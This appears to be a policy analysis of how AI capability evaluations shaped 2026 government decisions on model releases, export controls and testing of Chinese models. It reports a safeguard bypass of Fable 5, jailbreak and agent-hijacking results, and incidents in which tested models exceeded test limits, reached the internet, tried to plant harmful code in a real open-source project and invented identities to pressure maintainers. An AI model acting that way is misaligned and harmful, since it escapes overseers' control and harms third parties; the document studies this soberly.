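| Finished all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | No significant difference (P = 0.759) |
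| Finished cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | Just short of significance (P = 0.059) |
| Finished cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | Significant (P = 0.025) |
| Success on a typical task, all tasks pooled | 1.4 times as likely | – | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 times |

The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. A campaigner could truthfully say that AI helped novices at nearly every stage, and a developer that it did not help them finish. The main outcome deserves the most weight as a test of the original question, because the team chose it before seeing the data. The team added the pooled estimate after seeing how few people had finished.

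So few people finished that the trial's finding of "no significant effect" does not rule out a substantial one. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The two studies are compatible. Getting a feasible protocol is an early step, and a novice who has one still has to keep cells alive and notice when something has gone wrong. In the laboratory trial, participants with access to models requested their first materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones at about the same rate as participants without access. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

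The evidence does conflict on whether novices who use a model more are more likely to succeed. AISI says they were in its internal laboratory studies, but Hong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the cell culture task and did not find it. Neither comparison is very strong, because participants chose how much to use the models, and keener participants may both ask more questions and do better work.

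A member of the team, writing for METR (2026), reports that the trial's result surprised most of the experts and skilled forecasters who had tried to predict it, and that several lowered their estimates of current risk. The experts and forecasters had expected 27% of participants with models to finish, and 12% of those without. But the participants used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against treating the result as a worst case.

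### Questions that testing leaves open

In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, gave the name "trans-scientific" to questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate by half a percent. The question is factual, but testing it directly would take about 8 billion mice. He also counted questions about values as trans-scientific, such as which research a society should fund.

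"How likely is this model to cause an epidemic in the next five years?" is the kind of question Weinberg described. It has an answer, but nobody can run the experiment, the event is rare, and both the models and the people who might misuse them will change before the five years are up. Testers can measure parts of it, such as how many novices can grow cells. To turn those measurements into a probability, someone has to guess how many people want to cause an epidemic and how hard they would try.

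Officials and companies should not label a question unanswerable when answering it is merely expensive. Whether Mythos Preview could attack a defended network was an open question in April 2026, for example, but a tester could have found out by building such a network and running the model against it.

Three judgements remain after testing, including which actor to consider. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run for UK AISI with 157 people of different skill levels. On the easiest of three complete attacks, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technically trained participants, though most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. Hardly anyone finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. An official worried about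 amateurs would want to know more about the 18-point increase, but one worried about a foreign intelligence service would learn almost nothing from the trial because no participant had comparable capabilities.

Someone also has to decide which harm matters. The laboratory trial tested novices on established procedures, and the METR writer notes that it did not directly address other dangers, such as AI helping a team of experts design a new weapon. That danger is harder to test because experts are harder to recruit and success at something new is harder to define. Governments could therefore end up giving priority to the harms that are easiest to test, whether or not those matter most.

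Officials also have to decide how much risk to accept. The METR writer suggests that a few months of elevated risk between trials may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. Someone else could accept every number in the trial and still disagree. The pooled estimate ranges from models making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them 2.6 times as likely. Two officials could both read that estimate correctly and respond differently. One who mainly fears an engineered epidemic would plan for the high end, while one who mainly fears cutting researchers off from a useful tool would wait for a larger trial.

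## Have evaluation results changed what governments did?

In 2026 the US government began to intervene in the release of particular AI models, so there are now some decisions to examine. Useful questions about each are whether officials had a relevant test result in time, whether they cited it, and whether a different result would plausibly have changed the decision.

The table lists the main decisions in order. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are Anthropic models from June, and GPT-5.6 is an OpenAI model from a few weeks later.

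| Date in 2026 | Decision | Test evidence at the time | Did it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Anthropic's own tests | Probably, but a company decided, not a government |
| June 2 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Several tests and demonstrations of Mythos Preview | It probably put the subject on the agenda, though no particular result stands out |
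| June 12 | Commerce Department puts export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CAISI's tests; Amazon's test of a safeguard | Amazon's probably did; CAISI's apparently did not |
| June 26–30 | Commerce relaxes the controls | CAISI and NSA checks of Anthropic's repairs | Yes, by one official's account |
| June 25 – July 9 | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, then releases it | A month of government previews; further CAISI tests | The previews probably did; the later tests are unclear |
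| August | UK AISI changes how it runs tests | An incident during its own testing | Yes |
| September 29 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord | Unknown | The record is too thin |

### Mythos Preview and the executive order

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April without any government telling it to. The company had found that the model could discover unknown flaws in software, even in open-source code that specialists had examined for decades, and combine them into working attacks. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic called this program Project Glasswing.

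This was probably instrumental use, because the tests came before the decision, were directly relevant to it and led Anthropic to forgo sales. But the restriction also advertised the model's power, so the sacrifice seems a little smaller.

UK AISI published its results six days after the announcement, so they cannot have influenced the restriction, but they could still have influenced governments. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and that security experts widely cited its findings. Four days after AISI published, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles to discuss the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports the meeting but does not connect it with AISI's results.

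Executive Order 14409 followed on June 2, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its published text mentions no model, company or test result, and says only that advanced AI introduces "new national security considerations". Its provisions, however, match what the model had demonstrated. Besides setting up the classified testing process, the order directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse through which government and industry find software flaws, confirm them and distribute fixes. The Treasury is a surprising choice to lead this work, but Bessent had been among the first officials to warn about Mythos, largely because of what AI-driven attacks could do to the financial system. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) credits him with helping to finish the order.

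An order like this would have been unlikely without Mythos. A year earlier, the same administration had announced that it would rescind export rules on AI because they would stifle innovation. Anthropic says it worked with the government on the approach behind the order for ten weeks, up to the end of June, which would mean the work began about two weeks after the model was announced. Learning about the model's abilities therefore probably changed officials' views on what the government should do. They could have learned about these abilities from Anthropic's claims, from AISI's tests or from using the model themselves, and the public evidence does not show which.

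Lobbying had more influence on the order's terms. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), Trump called off a signing ceremony in May at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* notes that industry representatives had argued that a longer review period would slow product releases. The changes may have been few, since Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the final text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. Still, the White House could not have used test results to determine how many days of delay developers should accept.

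A secret result may have mattered more than any published one. Mythos reportedly found flaws in classified systems during a test. If so, officials had a reason to act that they would not have had from a test on a simulated network, because the flaws were in their own systems. The NSA had access to the model by April, but Axios could not establish how the agency was using it, and the order mentions no such finding. Outsiders cannot tell whether the test happened early enough to influence the order, or whether the people drafting the order knew about the test.

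### The export controls of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted Glasswing partners for defensive work.

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and that officials had not objected.

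On June 11, during a call with White House officials about something else, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The officials referred him to Bessent. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

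According to an Anthropic source, the government told the company at 1 p.m. on June 12 to take both models down within 90 minutes. Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

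Amazon's researchers had tested a safeguard, and their result was limited evidence of how dangerous the underlying model was. Once the safeguard no longer blocked it, Fable 5 identified some software flaws and in one case produced code showing how to exploit one. How much that mattered depended on whether people could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same code.

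Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Other cybersecurity experts wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same problem.

Anthropic presented the comparison with other models to officials that day, but it did not persuade them. They maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous abilities. An administration official also told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. This argument about capability is reasonable in principle, because a way around a safeguard is worse when the model is more dangerous. But it would need evidence that the bypass gave access to the model's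 stronger abilities, and nobody has published any. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of them.

Others put more weight on Anthropic's response to the finding than on the finding itself. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Amodei had called the problem minor and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

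Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, gave a more formal justification to a House committee in July. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of distributing the model. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said CAISI was the part of the department that made such assessments. In S&P Global's (2026) account of the hearing, he cited no CAISI finding. He also said other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to.

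CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, had reportedly been briefed on the model's abilities. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that these evaluations had little influence on what happened. It attributes the directive to a struggle for influence among Sacks, Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and, apparently to a lesser extent, Lutnick. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington the following week while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit in France.

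Kessler's testimony and Transformer's account could both be true, because officials can have an assessment and still decide for other reasons. But the timing makes Kessler's version hard to accept in full. The government issued its ultimatum within a day of Amazon reporting its finding, so CAISI would have had at most a day to assess it. Officials could perhaps have reproduced one demonstration in that time, but comparing it properly with what other models could do would have been harder.

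According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and so before anyone at Amazon had found anything. Anthropic had shown the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, and officials had approved it. The company then told them that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. On this account, the Amazon finding was the last straw, as Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* puts it. Gizmodo also points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. The Post's story does make Amazon's part look smaller.

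The way Commerce later relaxed the controls suggests that the government had pulled Fable 5 because of its safeguard and Mythos 5 because of who was using it abroad. Once Anthropic had repaired the safeguard, Fable 5 became available again worldwide, to foreigners as well as Americans. Mythos 5 came back only for a set of US organizations, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating over its foreign partners. Amazon's finding was relevant to the concern about Fable 5 but had little bearing on the one about Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and depended on Anthropic's choice of customers.

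The government might well have restricted Mythos 5 abroad even if Amazon had found nothing. It seems less likely that it would have forced Fable 5 offline that Friday, three days after a launch it had not opposed. In that limited sense, a test result did change what the government did, though this does not show that the result was good evidence for the decision. The result came from an investor's test of a safeguard and reached the cabinet through a telephone call, while the government's own testers were in a position to explain what it meant.

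Another possible explanation is a grudge against Anthropic. In February the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that some observers suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, and that Commerce could end such speculation by publishing its concerns. Commerce had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. The article says the legal basis was probably the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a license. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never so broadly.

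Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would have suited Anthropic in June, when it thought the technical facts supported its case, but the proposal has merit regardless. If a statute had required Commerce to state its finding and answer the company's evidence, officials would have had to explain why the comparison with other models did not matter. The requirement might also have slowed them down, and a delay would be a real drawback if the next bypass were serious.

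### Conditions for putting the models back

In the weeks after June 12, officials made more direct use of test results. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA found the company's changes inadequate and told it so, and that it then made more. Agency heads then approved the changes one by one. On June 26, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and on June 30 it lifted the controls.

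On this account, the testers' judgement came before the decision, bore directly on it, and was unwelcome to Anthropic, which lost more time making further repairs. If CAISI and the NSA had accepted the first version, Fable 5 would probably have returned sooner and with weaker safeguards. Anthropic confirms part of this account, saying that it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts harmless programming work more often.

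The case still has weaknesses. The claim that CAISI and the NSA rejected the first repairs comes from one unnamed official, who had good reason to present the episode as a careful technical process. Commerce also faced political pressure. Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed it to work with Anthropic on restoring access. DW, citing a copy seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls also referred to promises about future conduct, including proactively detecting and addressing security risks. Those promises had little to do with how well the new filter worked.

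Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI has not published its assessment. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's testers thought highly of protections that their own department had found too weak to leave in use, which is also awkward for the government. CAISI might reply that a system can be very strong overall and still have one flaw worth fixing. That would justify asking for a repair, but it is a weaker argument for taking the model away from everyone in the meantime.

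### The delay and release of GPT-5.6

On June 25, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. The government had never before asked an American company to hold back a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to ensure such models had adequate safeguards.

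Officials had some basis for that judgement, because OpenAI had been showing them the model for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The evidence therefore came before the request and was relevant to it, and officials would presumably not have made such a request for a weaker model. The case is also some evidence against the idea that the administration had merely been punishing Anthropic, because the administration was on much better terms with OpenAI. But OpenAI got gentler treatment, with a request instead of an order and a launch to around 20 partners instead of a shutdown.

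Nobody has said publicly what "Mythos-like" means or who decided that GPT-5.6 qualified. On June 25 the administration was still building its testing framework, so no agreed threshold existed. UK AISI's spring tests had put the earlier GPT-5.5 close to Mythos Preview on the simulated corporate network, yet GPT-5.5 was widely available. The White House may have been comparing GPT-5.6 with the stronger Mythos 5, or using classified tests in which the models ranked differently. Or the events of June 12 may have made officials more cautious about any powerful model.

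The role of the later tests is harder to judge. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the administration had then given OpenAI permission to release the model. A White House official rejected this description and said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing and scope of a release.

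If the official was right, no test result could have formally blocked GPT-5.6, but a worrying one might have stopped the launch in practice. OpenAI said the government supported a broader launch unless the extra testing raised concerns. The company had just seen Lutnick shut down a competitor's products, so it probably would not have launched if the government had objected.

But the tests apparently raised no serious concern, so nobody had to find out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in late June that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after the limited one. It came on July 9, thirteen days later. CAISI may have examined the model thoroughly and found no reason to delay it further, or the White House may have settled on a short delay in advance and used the time for testing. The schedule fits both explanations. Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally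 involved in the decisions to delay and then approve the model, which slightly favors the second.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement but wrote at the time of the limited launch that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. It argued that the process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders.

### Advice in Britain

The British government had no comparable control over American companies' releases, but it could decide whether to warn British organizations about what the models could do. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defense agency, gives such warnings, and Transformer lists it among the agencies UK AISI works with. In April, the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos Preview through AISI.

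Transformer judges that AISI has more influence within its government than CAISI, although neither has direct regulatory powers. It reports that AISI's findings feed into regulation and that AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. AISI's results therefore probably reach people who give advice or set policy, but these links do not show that a particular result changed what those people did. Transformer gives no example of NCSC advice that changed.

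An example of an evaluation result changing a decision would be hard to recognize. The basic security advice in AISI's write-up of Mythos Preview would have been sound even if the model had failed every test. A high score can change how urgently people follow that advice, for instance whether a hospital installs an update this week or next month. This is probably instrumental use, but spread over thousands of small decisions.

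AISI's effect on developers is easier to see. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that the companies could not disclose, since officials reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #75*). A tester who reports a weakness to the developer before launch can get it fixed without a decision by any official.

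British testing may have had more influence than American testing partly because the decisions were different. AISI advised on cheap precautions that hardly anyone opposed. In CAISI's case, cabinet members themselves made the decisions, which affected a company worth nearly a trillion dollars. AISI might have had just as little say if British ministers had held the power to take Fable 5 offline.

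### Did incidents matter more than scores?

A skeptic could argue that governments react when things go wrong and largely ignore evaluation scores. The events of 2026 seem to be good evidence for this, because AI models caused real security incidents in the summer and a voluntary pact followed in the autumn.

The two incidents that drew the most attention both happened during evaluations. According to Paubox, OpenAI said on July 27 that its models, including the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had caused a security incident. OpenAI had been running a cyber benchmark called ExploitGym in an isolated research environment, with some safeguards deliberately reduced. The models reached the internet and identified Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, as a likely source of information about the benchmark.

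On July 28, UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and it disclosed the cause a week later. It had been comparing a new simulated network with an existing one, using seven models over 122 runs. In 10 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took a total of 19 malicious actions against targets outside the test, CyberScoop reports. They tried to insert harmful code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainers to accept it.

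AISI had deliberately given these models internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, so unlike OpenAI's models they had not escaped from anything. It had also switched off the developers' filters. These conditions were quite different from ordinary use but standard for a capability test, so the incident showed that the testing itself can be dangerous.

These incidents cannot explain most of what the US government did, because Trump signed the executive order, Lutnick imposed and lifted the export controls, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before either incident became public. The June 2 order had already given agencies 60 days to produce a voluntary testing framework, and they met that deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the White House finished the framework within weeks of AI agents breaking into real companies.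 The incidents may have affected the framework's contents, but outsiders cannot check because it is secret.

A stronger version of the skeptic's argument is that officials respond more to concrete demonstrations than to scores. Mythos Preview impressed them by finding flaws in software that real companies used. Amazon's report, whatever its merits, described a specific failure in a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and a cabinet secretary could understand it in one telephone call. A score on a simulated network needs more explanation. Four decisions in one summer are limited evidence, but they all fit this version at least as well as the idea that scores drove policy.

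But testing produced both the demonstrations and the scores. People at Anthropic and Amazon made their findings because they were testing models. If a government stopped funding evaluations because only incidents seem to matter, it would also lose many of the demonstrations, or would hear about them only when a company chose to report them.

The August incident changed the behavior of at least one government body. AISI said that it had altered its testing procedures as a result and that the incident pointed to a "shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). On October 1 it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work, and later that month an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. This is the clearest instrumental use of the year, because AISI published an embarrassing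 finding and made changes in response to it. But the changes concerned only AISI's own laboratory, and it needed no one else's agreement to make them.

OpenAI (2026) said that two outside testers had found its models acting beyond the intended limits of a test, and that this showed the importance of cooperation across the industry.

The White House accord of September 29 came two months later, so the incidents could have contributed to it. Some of its content fits that explanation. For example, hiring external auditors is a sensible response to learning that a developer can lose control of a model inside its own laboratory, whereas a high score on a hacking test would more naturally have led to limits on release.

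But the idea of a voluntary industry standard predates the incidents. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return on June 30, it proposed working with its competitors and the government to develop a shared standard for security and evaluation. It also promised to give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. By then, the government had kept Anthropic's best products off the market for nearly three weeks.

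The other companies had their own reasons to want an agreement. Kessler told Congress in July that developers now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A company that signs a voluntary accord may be responding to the danger its models pose, the risk of receiving a letter like Lutnick's, or both. An outsider would probably need the negotiators' drafts and messages to tell which mattered more.

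## When does an evaluation work as advocacy?

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 probably moved the US government because a cabinet secretary could understand it in one phone call. People often choose a test, or a way of presenting one, to have that kind of effect. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguished experiments from demonstrations in his 1988 article "Public Experiments and Displays of Virtuosity". Experimenters don't know how an experiment will come out, and specialists may argue for years about what the outcome means, whereas people who stage a demonstration are already confident of the outcome and want to convince an audience.

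### A train crash for the cameras

Collins's case was a staged train crash. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in strong containers called flasks, and the public was uneasy about it. On July 17, 1984, the board ran a 239-ton train into a flask at 100 miles an hour while millions watched on television, according to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*. Amusing Planet's *The Nuclear Flask Train Crash Test* (2024) describes tiered seating beside the track, live commentary over loudspeakers, music and refreshment tents. Discover reports that the flask lost 0.26 of its 100 pounds of internal pressure and that the whole program cost about £4 million.

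The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, said on camera that people not convinced by this were "not going to be convinced by anything". Collins and Pinch (2002), in *Crash!*, quote him from a film about the event made by the board's own public affairs department.

IFLScience's *On July 17, 1984, millions of people tuned in to watch* points out that the engineers learned little from the crash that they could not have learned from ordinary tests. They had also dropped and crushed flasks in less public tests, so the show had real engineering behind it. But viewers saw one flask survive one train crash, and they could not tell from the film how a flask would fare in a long tunnel fire or whether some other collision would have been worse. Marshall nevertheless told them not to worry at all about the transport of spent fuel. Collins worried that people watching from a distance mistake a demonstration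 for an experiment, and so miss the choices that made the outcome likely.

Staging an event does not guarantee its outcome. In December 1984, American aviation officials deliberately crashed an airliner full of a fuel that was supposed to resist catching fire, and the plane burst into flames. A useful question about an AI evaluation is therefore whether its result could have embarrassed the people who ran it.

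### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The first, published on September 30, 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks.

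In the security tests, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to obey malicious instructions that would divert them from the user's task. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models did.

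Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was much more careful in its own text. It did not claim that any model was superior "on any specific task or in general", and it acknowledged limitations in its methods, as MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags* noted at the time.

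Only part of this was a dangerous capability evaluation, and Lutnick's framing reversed the usual reading of that part. A low score on hacking tasks is normally reassuring, because it means the model is less useful to an attacker. In a contest between countries, the same score counts as a weakness in the product, and a high American score counts as a sign of leadership. CAISI's later comparisons have the same feature. In July 2026 it published a report on a Chinese model that scored 21% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The report gave Mythos Preview's score, 57%, for comparison.

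CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. In 2026 it tested two other prominent Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

| Tested | Published | Main American comparisons | Main result | Result in the Chinese model's favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark | None among the key findings |
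| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Level with an American model from 6 months earlier, or 4 months earlier in cyber | No publicly known hijacking attack worked on it |

The tone changed along with the results. CAISI's (2026) summary of the GLM-5.2 findings calls the model's safeguards and security "mixed" and does not quote Lutnick. The page on V4 Pro doesn't quote him either, so the change may reflect house style more than how useful each result was to him.

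### How sound were the tests?

The sharpest attack on the 2025 evaluation came from Eric Hartford, who makes AI models without built-in refusals and so has a stake in open models. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He objected that CAISI had used private benchmarks that nobody else could check, had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and had tested for Chinese bias but not for American bias. He also argued that the warnings blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded model on one's own computer, which does not.

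Some of this is persuasive. Testing for one government's narratives and no other's suits the tester. The comparison included only one open American model, gpt-oss, so Hartford may be right that open models in general have weaker safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) adds that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's newest model, but that would have been hard because DeepSeek released it that same week.

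The complaint about private benchmarks is weaker, as the evaluation of V4 Pro shows. A public benchmark's questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well without being more capable. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On a set that included unpublished tests, CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's reported scores to check that it was running the model properly.

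CAISI calculated the eight-month figure using a method from educational testing, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI found the values that best fit all the scores, weighting its five subject areas equally, and then found when an American model first matched V4 Pro's ability. On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

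Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, traced most of that difference to three benchmarks. The first is private, and CAISI scored the second differently from the public leaderboard. The third is the only cyber benchmark in the published score table, and CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of its tasks and estimated the rest. A similar index from Epoch AI has put the gap at three to seven months since early 2025. Brand and Lambert thought that CAISI's simple test software understated what the models could do with the tools they had trained on.

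It isn't surprising that so few benchmarks drive the result. On the three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%, so most of the difference has to come from harder benchmarks. The partly estimated cyber score is a better objection, because cyber makes up a fifth of the total. Brand thinks the true gap is smaller than Lambert does. But the American models lead in both Epoch AI's and CAISI's figures, so the dispute is about the size of the lead.

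CAISI seems to have treated GLM-5.2 fairly too. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and the scores would have been 5–10% lower without it. CAISI reported that the model refused most overtly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak, but never refused when testers simply set it to work building exploits. AISI used its own tests and put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber, which agrees well with CAISI's result. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

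The 2026 evaluations were therefore experiments by Collins's standard. CAISI did not control the results, and some of them were favorable to DeepSeek and Z.ai. The press could still present the evaluations as a contest. The Decoder titled its article *China is falling behind in the AI race*, whereas CAISI wrote that American models tend to lead by roughly eight months.

### Choosing whom to test

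Even when each test is sound, the choice of which models to test can serve a cause. Since the center became CAISI, every evaluation of a named model in NIST's list of its news has been of a Chinese model. NIST says the center's mission includes representing American interests abroad and helping secure US dominance of international standards. The focus on Chinese models also has more ordinary reasons. The Action Plan requires CAISI to publish these evaluations, and CAISI can download an open model without permission. It tests unreleased American models under agreements with companies that may not want the results made public.

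The value of these comparisons to American policy became an argument for keeping CAISI's work public. After reports in June 2026 that officials had told the center to stop publishing, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials in its defense. Budd (2026) praised it for "highlighting, in a public fashion, the relative capability of leading Chinese AI models" and for helping businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. He also argued that open findings help researchers generally, so his case did not rest only on their political usefulness. But he would have had to make a different case if a test had ranked a Chinese model first.

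CAISI continued the series after June, whatever officials had told it that month. It published the GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after Budd wrote, and six days later it and UK AISI published a joint test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) opens with the finding that the model performs significantly below the best American ones. It reports further down that, in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated corporate attack that no model had finished before Mythos Preview. A British hospital might care more about that result. Moonshot AI was due to make the model available for download four days after the assessment was published.

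### Showing legislators what a model can do

Non-profit groups sometimes have a model do something alarming in front of legislators and their staff to show what it can do. These are demonstrations in Collins's sense, since the presenters have normally tried the example beforehand and know that it works. A legislator who watches one learns that the model can do it, which is worth knowing and may be new to them, but not how often the model fails or how much of the same help a search engine would have given.

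In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that its investigators had developed detailed plans for terrorist attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the products' safeguards, according to Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*. GAO is harder to dismiss than a campaign group because it works for Congress as a whole and doesn't depend on donations from people worried about AI. It is also difficult for any one company to present the failure as a rival's problem, because GAO tested four companies' products.

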